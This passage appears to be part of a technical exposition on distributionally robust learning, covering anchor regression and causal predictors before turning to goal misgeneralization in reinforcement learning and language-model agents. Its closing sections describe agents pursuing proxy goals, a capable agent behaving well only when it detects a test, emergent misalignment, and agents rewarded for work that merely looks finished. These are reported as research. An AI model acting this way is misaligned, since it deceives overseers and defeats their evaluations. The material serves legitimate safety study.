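Suppose that half of the harvests in the sample were good, and a drier climate reduces this share to 30%. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.08. A confidence ball around 20 records has a radius of about 0.10, so it contains the new distribution. A ball around 100 records is smaller and doesn't contain it, so the user with more data has less protection against the same change in climate.

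Wasserstein radii shrink more slowly as the sample grows when there are many variables, so a ball around a fairly large sample may still contain some real shifts. This protection is accidental because it depends on the number of variables, not on anything known about the future. A user who wants to protect against shifts deliberately can add a second term, δ, to the radius. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the sample lies within ε of the training distribution and the test distribution lies within δ of it, a ball of radius ε + δ around the sample contains the test distribution. More data reduces ε towards zero but leaves δ unchanged, and data from the training distribution alone isn't enough to choose δ.

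The full intervention set allows interventions of any strength, so no size has to be chosen. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider this too conservative, since real disturbances are seldom arbitrarily large. Their γ limits the strength, but the user has to choose γ.

### Reading γ as a percentile

If the anchors, the features and the target are jointly normal, one can choose γ by deciding how many districts the predictor should work for. Let R be the prediction error and R_A the part that the anchors explain. In a district with given anchor values, the expected squared error is

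E[(R − R_A)²] + R_A²

The first term is the same in every district. R_A is normal with mean zero, so R_A² is E[R_A²] times a χ² variable with one degree of freedom. Any percentile of the expected loss across districts is therefore the anchor regression objective, with γ equal to the same percentile of that χ² distribution. The 90th percentile corresponds to γ = 2.71, the 95th to 3.84 and the 99th to 6.63. Least squares has γ = 1, so it minimizes the 68th percentile.

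The 3.84 is the same number as in the confidence radius, but here we don't divide it by n, because districts differ no matter how many farms we sample in each.

The values of γ also don't depend on the number of anchors, because R_A is always a single normal variable. A set that contained 95% of the shifts themselves would have to be larger, with γ = 18.3 for ten anchors. The smaller value is enough because it only has to bound each predictor's loss in 95% of districts, and the remaining 5% may differ between predictors.

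This rule assumes that future districts come from the same population as the training districts, so it doesn't cover a first price decree.

In the three-variable example with an anchor of variance 1 on the price X2, anchor regression gives (1 + γ, 1)/(2 + γ). Suppose the price later shifts by a fixed amount s. The risks are:

| Predictor | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
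| γ = 3.84 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| γ = 16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Causal predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best γ for a known shift is s². Choosing γ too large raises the risk by at most 0.5 over the best choice, while choosing it too small can raise the risk without limit. When the size of the shift is unknown, a larger γ is therefore safer in this example, unless large shifts are very unlikely.

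### Choosing the size on held-out environments

A common alternative is to leave out each training environment in turn and fit the predictor on the others with several values of γ. The user then keeps the γ with the lowest average error on the left-out environments.

In the example, the price shift in a held-out district has a mean square of 1, as in the other districts. The average risk on held-out districts is therefore lowest at γ = 1, apart from sampling error, so the procedure returns ordinary least squares. It estimates the size of past shifts, so users can't rely on it to decide whether to prepare for larger ones.

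Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, ran into this problem with data on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The database served as the anchor. They treated six databases as the core and set aside the other three in advance as "truly out-of-distribution", including one from a Chinese children's hospital. They used these three mainly for testing. Held-out selection typically gave a γ between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the other three.

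The databases' summary statistics give a rough idea of how much too small γ was. One task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys work. Its average was between 0.12 and 0.27 in the six core databases and −0.38 in the children's hospital. The hospital's average is about ten times as far from the core databases' common average as a core database's typically is, which would suggest a γ of about 100. This estimate is crude because it uses only the target, and the features may explain part of the difference.

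Londschien and colleagues found it problematic to choose γ by the largest held-out error instead of the average, although this might seem closer to the purpose of the method. Some databases contain patients who are simply harder to predict, and the errors differed far more between databases than between values of γ, so the largest error need not come from the largest shift.

Prior knowledge about the size of the shift is also hard to use because the best γ depends on the strength of the conventional penalty on large coefficients. In the linear models, whenever that strength rose by a factor of ten, the best γ fell by a factor of about ten. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation. A ridge penalty, one of those they tried, protects against measurement error in the features, so the two kinds of protection may partly replace each other.

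The exact value of γ may matter less in some applications. In gene expression experiments, Sola and colleagues found that their nonlinear method's performance levelled off once γ was above 10.

### Intensive care

Londschien and colleagues tested linear anchor regression and *anchor boosting*, a new version that replaces the linear function with a sum of many small decision trees. The minimax theorem doesn't cover the tree version. They compared each model with the same model at γ = 1, which has no anchor penalty.

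For predicting creatinine, a γ above 1 reduced the trees' mean squared error by about 1% on four databases and by about 3% on the children's hospital data. The linear model improved by about 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. For predicting acute kidney injury, the trees improved on a measure suited to rare events, by about 1% on some databases and 4% on the children's hospital data. These gains are for favourable values of γ, which held-out selection did not necessarily choose, so they show how much improvement is possible when the set's size is chosen well.

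To judge whether such small percentages matter, the researchers asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. In the best cases, the penalty roughly doubled that number, including for the trees on older records from a Boston hospital and the linear model on a database of 207 American hospitals. The largest percentage gain was on the children's hospital, but the external model was of little use there, since fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match it even with the penalty.

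The anchor set describes only some of the shifts between hospitals. It contains changes in averages along the directions in which the training databases differ. The hospitals also differed in equipment, treatment policies, patient selection and missing variables, and the amount of noise clearly varied. Still, the gains tended to be largest for the databases least like the training data, as the theory predicts.

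The penalty also helped on some databases when diagnosis codes served as anchors. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so they depend on what happened to the patient and aren't valid anchors. Because the penalty can help even with invalid anchors, the method is more widely usable, but a lower error is weak evidence for the causal model behind it.

### House prices

Freni and colleagues tested their random forests on California house values from the 1990 census. The data cover 20,640 small areas, with six features for each, such as income and the age of the houses. They divided the 25 largest counties into five groups of neighbours, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The table gives the mean squared error in the worst of the five held-out counties.

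| Held-out group | Linear regression | Ordinary forest | Group DRO, neural network | Forest with smallest maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.98 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| II | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| III | 1.23 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 0.59 |
| IV | 0.96 | 0.79 | 1.37 | 0.76 |
| V | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

The forest that minimizes the largest risk had the lowest error in four groups. It improved on the ordinary forest by 3% to 23% in those groups, and three of the improvements were statistically significant. In group II, it was 24% worse. Across 200 random draws of five test counties, it beat the ordinary forest in 126.

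The neural network did worse than an ordinary forest, as in their simulation, but this time in every group. It uses the same ambiguity set and objective as the new forest, so its poor results come from the model class or the training, not the set.

A held-out county may not be a mixture of the training counties. Models trained on other counties consistently predicted prices badly in San Francisco, Marin and San Mateo, whereas errors varied much less when training and test data came from the same county. This suggests that the features relate to prices differently in those three counties, not just that prices are noisier. Freni and colleagues' guarantee beyond mixtures probably doesn't apply either, because incomes are unlikely to have the same distribution in every Californian county.

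The experiment also uses no causal knowledge beyond the division into counties. It is evidence that sets built from environments can help, but it does not test whether predictors should use only causes.

### Gene expression

Laboratory data on genes are closer to the causal theory, because researchers know which gene they disturbed. Sola and colleagues used measurements of single human cells and selected the ten genes with the highest expression, one as the target and the other nine as features. They trained on 11,485 undisturbed cells and on ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. They tested on cells with interventions on other genes that were not recorded in the data.

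Their method, CIRRL, generally had lower errors than neural networks trained in the ordinary way or by invariant risk minimization, especially at larger values of γ. Again, the shift only partly matched the assumptions. An intervention on an unrecorded gene changes a hidden variable, and it lies in the set only if its effects on the ten recorded genes resemble those of the training interventions. Since there were ten environments for ten genes, one of the training interventions must have acted on the target itself. CIRRL's set can include such an intervention, but the causal predictor's set excludes it.

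Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, used the same source of data and tried to find the causes of a target gene with *invariant causal prediction*. This method tests every set of features for invariance across the training environments and keeps the features that all the accepted sets share. It accepted no sets, so a user could not have identified the causal predictor. The researchers attributed this to the many unobserved variables that affect the ten genes. CIRRL could still produce a predictor, because using an uncertainty set of limited strength doesn't require finding an invariant group of features.

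A set that is too large can also hurt performance. In simulations by Sola and colleagues, invariant risk minimization did worse than ordinary training. They suggest this happened because the shifts were finite, while the method is designed for arbitrarily strong ones.

None of these studies of patients, houses and genes compared its method with an f-divergence or Wasserstein ball, so they show gains only over ordinary training. The King County experiment by Liu and colleagues did compare two Wasserstein balls, and the one with learned transport costs did better, but one experiment is weak support for a general claim.

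### When ordinary training does as well

Kostin and colleagues write that ordinary training frequently beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. They cite three studies, including *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt. They say this happens because the training data usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and because even the correct invariant features may predict poorly where the model is used.

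Their own example separates the two. It extends the three-variable example to two causes, X1 and X2, and two effects, X3 and X4, again with noises of variance 1. In the test distribution, the averages of both causes and of X3 shift by t, while the mechanism of X4 stays the same. With unlimited training data, the risks are:

| Features | Risk after the shift |
|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| Both causes and the stable effect X4 | 1/2 |
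| Both causes | 1 |

Using all the features is better than using only the causes until the shift t reaches 2.45, which is more than one standard deviation of X3, and better than using the best invariant set until t reaches 1.22. For smaller shifts, ordinary training predicts better than the causal methods even when the causal graph is known and the estimates are perfect, because the intervention set is much larger than the change that occurred.

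The causal approach can also fail for lack of information. Suppose only the average of X1 differs between two training environments. Invariant causal prediction then selects X1 but not X2. The risk of a predictor that uses X1 alone grows without limit, because X2 also shifts outside the training environments. Group DRO, invariant risk minimization and V-REx all return the predictor with all four features, since the training environments contain no evidence that X3 is unreliable. The predictor that uses both causes would be safe against any t, but these methods can't find it.

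A benchmark result in favour of ordinary training may therefore mean that the shifts were mild, that the method chose the wrong features, or that the mechanism of the target changed. The average error alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, and neither does the number of causal features used. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) compared an algorithm that learns simple rules with a version designed to select causes, on six tabular datasets from the TableShift benchmark. The causal version used more causal features on four of the six, but the ordinary version also used some, as expected, since causes are often good predictors.

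### A few labelled records from the new place

If the user can obtain even a few records with known outcomes from the test distribution, they can avoid much of the guesswork about the size of the set. Kostin and colleagues study a procedure that trains one predictor for each plausible set of features on the original data, then uses the new records to discard those that do badly. If two candidates differ in test risk by Δ, choosing the better one takes on the order of 1/Δ new records, provided that its excess risk is small. They prove that no procedure can reliably do so with fewer.

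In their example, the difference between using all four features and using the best invariant set is |t²/9 − 1/6|, which is 0.06 at t = 1 and 1.6 at t = 4. A large shift makes the wrong choice more harmful, but it is also easy to detect. Near t = 1.22, the choice is hard to make but hardly matters, because the difference is close to zero.

With many candidates, moderate shifts were the difficult case. In simulations with only four new records, the procedure did worse under these shifts than the best invariant predictor, and the gap grew with the number of candidates. With eight records, the gap was much smaller. Under large shifts, the procedure matched the risk of the best invariant predictor even when it started from all sixteen subsets of the features, without any causal knowledge.

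Londschien and colleagues measured how long external data remain useful as local data accumulate. For five of the six core databases, the other hospitals' data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. At first, refitting the external model on local patients worked best, with γ chosen by cross-validation on those patients. Once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own, ordinary training on their records alone did as well or better.

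## What does this say about agents that learn the wrong goal?

An agent trained by *reinforcement learning* chooses actions, whereas the predictors discussed so far estimate a target. Training makes the actions that earn reward more likely. The agent's *policy*, the rule that selects an action from what it observes, takes the place of the predictor. Like a predictor, a policy can rely on spurious features, and the agent may then pursue the wrong goal.

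*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something that was only correlated with the intended goal in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They argue that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes.

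### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left end and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place the agent could reach. The trained agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right end, but it generally ignored the coin.

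When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins elsewhere. In mazes, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that a mouse agent looking for cheese kept going to the cheese's usual location until the training positions covered quite a large region.

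It is also hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall or moving right. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall, so its policy was to move right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing at the wall.

Their formal definition compares the explanation that an agent is pursuing some reward in the new setting with the explanation that it is following a fixed rule without a goal. The agent misgeneralizes if the first explanation makes its behaviour more probable and it earns a low reward. In a small grid, an agent that walked to the goal's old position was assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed was assigned 0.07.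 *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify what counts as a low reward. This matters because a reward that is poor in an easy level may be the best possible in a hard one.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the reward depends on whether the agent touches the coin. A separate mechanism places the coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. The end of the level is therefore a spurious feature, like the grain price, while going to the coin corresponds to using the causal predictor. Each level is equivalent to a record, so the ambiguity set is a set of distributions over levels.

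If the coin never moves in training, the two policies earn the same reward in every training level and under any reweighting of those levels, so a standard f-divergence ball can't separate them at any radius. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors from diverse environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. But that requires environments in which the coin's position differs.

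Small changes to the pixels do not separate the two goals either, as long as the agent still recognizes the coin and the level. Large changes can even favour the wrong goal. Suppose the coin covers 20 pixels, each differing from the background by 1. Erasing the coin changes the image by a distance of √20, or about 4.5, while erasing it and drawing it elsewhere changes the image by √40, or about 6.3. Any ball around the original image that contains the image with the moved coin therefore also contains the one with no coin. If only the picture changes and the real coin stays at the end, a policy that looks for the coin fails, but one that moves right still succeeds. The ordinary Wasserstein ball had the same problem because it allowed rainfall to change without changing the harvest.

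The ambiguity set must therefore include versions of the game in which the coin is in a different place and the reward moves with it. If the set contains even one level with the coin in the middle, going to the end has a lower worst-case reward than going to the coin.

### Minimax regret over levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) takes the worst case over all distributions of levels that a game can generate. In its main example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*.

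Let V(π, θ) be the expected total reward, or *return*, of a policy π in level θ. The regret of the policy is

G(π, θ) = (largest possible return in θ) − V(π, θ)

and the DRO problem is

minimize over π:  sup { E_Λ[ G(π, θ) ] : Λ is any distribution over levels }

The worst distribution can put all its weight on a single level. Regret also measures how low a reward is relative to what the best policy could have earned in the same level.

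Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return. A level is *distinguishing* if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal and still fall more than C short of the best return for the true goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. If α is at most ε, then some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels is distinguishing, that policy's average return there is more than β·C below the best. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing training level, so its average loss is at most α.

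For example, suppose every maze is solvable and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then gets an average return of at least 0.99 times the best possible. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average return might produce this mouse. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it does not model which goals a network learns more easily.

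The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return under every distribution of levels. Because the policy observes the whole level, one policy can be optimal in all levels, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret under any distribution is also at most ε. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best average return under every distribution is within ε of the smallest worst-case regret.

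The two theorems use the same ε, but one assumes better training than the other. An *average* error of 0.02 allows complete failure in 2% of the levels. A *worst-case* error of 0.02 is much harder to achieve because it doesn't allow complete failure in any level.

Unlike the causal predictor in the three-variable example, a mouse that pursues the true goal gives up no performance in training, because it can see the cheese and doesn't need to know where it usually is. The trade-off returns if the mouse can see the cheese only from nearby, because looking in the corner first then helps it find the cheese in training.

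The guarantee is also weaker when the mouse can't see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, and the mouse can't see which and can open only one. Whatever it does, its worst-case regret over the two versions of this level is at least 0.5. The minimax criterion then allows a regret of 0.5 in every other level too, even where the mouse could easily do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined criterion could address this by going on to reduce regret in the remaining levels.

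### Why regret and not return

Maximizing the lowest return may seem simpler than minimizing the largest regret. But this fails when some levels are harder than others, as a comparison of two mice shows:

| Level | Return of a mouse that seeks the cheese | Return of a mouse that seeks the corner | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
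| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Lowest return* | 0 | 0 | |
| *Largest regret* | 0 | 1 | |

Both mice have a lowest return of 0, and so does every other policy, because no mouse can reach walled-off cheese. This criterion therefore can't choose between any policies. The walled-off level adds nothing to any policy's regret, so the largest regret comes from the level that separates the two goals.

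Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed this failure in training. When they selected mazes for low return, in most runs about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The mice trained this way performed badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

### Experiments with minimax regret

The experiments compared training methods in three maze games. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner, and in the second the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Most training levels of the third game had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had many keys and few chests. The share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one ranged from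 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at 0% and 100%.

Ordinary training sampled levels at random. The regret-based methods also stored levels where the current policy had high estimated regret, and trained on those. One, prioritized level replay, could only repeat levels it had already sampled, much as an f-divergence ball only reweights records. Another, ACCEL, also edited its stored levels, which is closer to moving records in a Wasserstein ball.

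With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in the first and third games unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the second game, about 1% was enough. In the first game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version of ACCEL, which used the exact best return of each level, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

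In practice, one usually has to estimate the best possible return, for example from the highest return achieved so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The mouse rarely earned a high return there by chance, so the highest return so far was a poor guide to the best possible one.

When the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, replaying levels could not help, because there were none to replay. ACCEL's edits did not help either if they left the cheese where it was, which amounts to an infinite transport cost for moving it. When the edits could move the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure.

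The number of distinguishing levels needed also depended on how the game presented the two goals. In the second game, the agent's input encoded the dish in six layers and the cheese in one. With one layer for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. More training helped a little, but after 1.5 billion steps ordinary training was still less robust at small shares than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

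### Hidden common causes in robust reinforcement learning

*Robust reinforcement learning* usually builds a ball around the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the distribution of a hidden common cause vary. Its example is a self-driving car that sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. The daily rhythm of human activity links brightness and traffic, although brightness does not cause traffic. A policy that has learned to associate darkness with light traffic may fail if a public event brings heavy traffic at night.

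Their ambiguity set contains distributions of the hidden variable within a chosen distance of the training distribution, while the mechanisms that turn this variable into traffic and brightness stay fixed. The set can therefore include large changes in the observed state without including every change of the same size. They prove that in some problems with T steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the optimal policy for this set has a worst-case return at least T/8 higher than the policy from an ordinary ball. This holds for every radius of the ordinary ball, provided the hidden variable may change enough. But the proof uses specially constructed problems, so it does not show how common such differences are.

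The practical algorithm can't observe the hidden variable, so it imitates changes in it by editing recorded states. It replaces one coordinate, such as brightness, with the value from another record that differs a lot in that coordinate but little in the others. A model with a learned causal graph then predicts the next state and reward. The algorithm trains on both real and edited records, which is a form of counterfactual data augmentation and does not directly solve the worst-case problem.

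The researchers tested it on eight driving and robot-arm tasks that they had designed to contain spurious correlations. Averaged over the tasks, with ordinary training in the original setting scaled to 1, the rewards were:

| Training method | Original setting | After the correlation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Uniform noise added to states | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Gaussian noise added to states | 0.92 | 0.31 |
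| Edited states and learned causal graph | 0.98 | 0.91 |

After the correlation changed, policies trained with added noise did slightly worse than those trained ordinarily. Adding noise did help the policies handle noise. In one robot-arm task with small random disturbances, it raised the reward from 0.77 to 0.96, and the causal method reached 0.94.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swapping coordinates can also break real causal relations. They tested the algorithm only on states with few dimensions, and performance fell in both settings when it edited more than about 80% of the data. Their results show that the policies lost reward, but not whether the failing agents were competently pursuing another goal. The results are therefore evidence about spurious features in general more than about goal misgeneralization.

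### Learning the reward from several experts

Both approaches assume the designer can supply the correct reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward from demonstrations, which adds another way to learn the wrong goal. If every expert walks to a coin at the end of the level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" explain the demonstrations equally well.

In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) treat each expert, or group of experts, as an environment. They assume that the experts share a true goal but prefer different ways of reaching it. Pooling the demonstrations can make a popular route look like part of the goal. They argue that group DRO over the experts may not help, because the peculiarities of the worst-fitting expert can dominate.

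They therefore add the penalty from invariant risk minimization. If φ denotes the features of a path, the penalty for expert group e is, in the simplest case,

‖ average of φ over the paths of group e − average of φ over the model's paths ‖²

The model has one average, so it can match every group only on features whose averages are the same across groups. The penalty therefore discourages features that reflect one group's habits.

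In a small grid, three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, and one route was much more common in the data. The ordinary method learned a reward that overfitted the demonstrated routes, while the penalty produced one that depended less on which group supplied the data. The researchers then learned rewards for five simulated walking robots and used them to train new policies after changing the robots' physics. When they changed body mass, the penalty improved the new policies' true reward over a wide range of changes for three of the robots and did not lower it for the other two.

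The reported results use the best penalty strengths for each robot, so a user without access to the true reward might see smaller gains. The robot demonstrations differed only because the researchers added noise to the actions of trained policies, which is a weak substitute for experts with different preferences. The method also can't distinguish the coin from the end of the level if the two coincide in every demonstration.

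### Who decides what may vary?

In each case, someone has to decide what may vary. Minimax regret does not require the designer to know the proxy goal, but the level generator must be able to move the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reply that simulators and learned world models can generate a very wide range of situations, which an adversary can search for cases nobody thought of. This makes the designer's task easier, since listing what can change takes less foresight than guessing what the agent will learn. But training still does not protect against changes in a variable that the generator leaves out.

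The reward must also be correct in the new levels. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. This was wrong if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, but the training reward did not distinguish between the two. We can't use regret to decide which goal was intended, because we need to know the goal to calculate the best possible return.

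Other work tries to avoid listing the changes in advance. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalized correctly after it continued to learn, without reward information, in levels with the coin elsewhere. This approach still requires access to the new levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict from the training procedure which goal an agent will pursue. The study evaluated agents from more than 100 training procedures in more than 250 new environments each, and its prediction method fitted the results well. A designer could use such predictions to identify which variables most need to vary.

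A capable agent might also recognize that it is in a test. Suppose every simulated level has some detail that real situations lack. A policy has zero regret in every simulated level if it seeks the coin when the detail is present and the end of the level when the detail is absent. The minimax theorem still holds, but real situations lie outside its ambiguity set, just as unseen values of the parents did for the causal predictor.

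Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful that minimax regret will improve with more capable systems, because these should be better at finding high-regret levels. But a better adversary can search only the levels it can create, so greater capability answers the objection only if the adversary can also make simulated levels indistinguishable from real ones.

### Language-model agents

The experiments on minimax regret, hidden common causes and invariant rewards used simulated games, cars and robots. So far, their results apply to language-model agents only by analogy.

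Language models provide more direct evidence of goal misgeneralization. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a test in which the language model Gopher evaluated expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. Gopher still asked a redundant question when an expression contained no variables. The number of unknown variables plays the same role as the position of the coin. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in many others. But broad misbehaviour does not by itself show that a model is competently pursuing a proxy goal.

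Language-model agents may also receive reward for work that only appears correct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that over a long task, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. The review finds that the evidence for process reward models, which evaluate intermediate steps, comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions.

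To apply minimax regret to such an agent, a developer would need to generate tasks that reward finished work differently from work that merely looks finished. They would also need to estimate the best achievable result for each task, which was already difficult in a maze with keys and chests.
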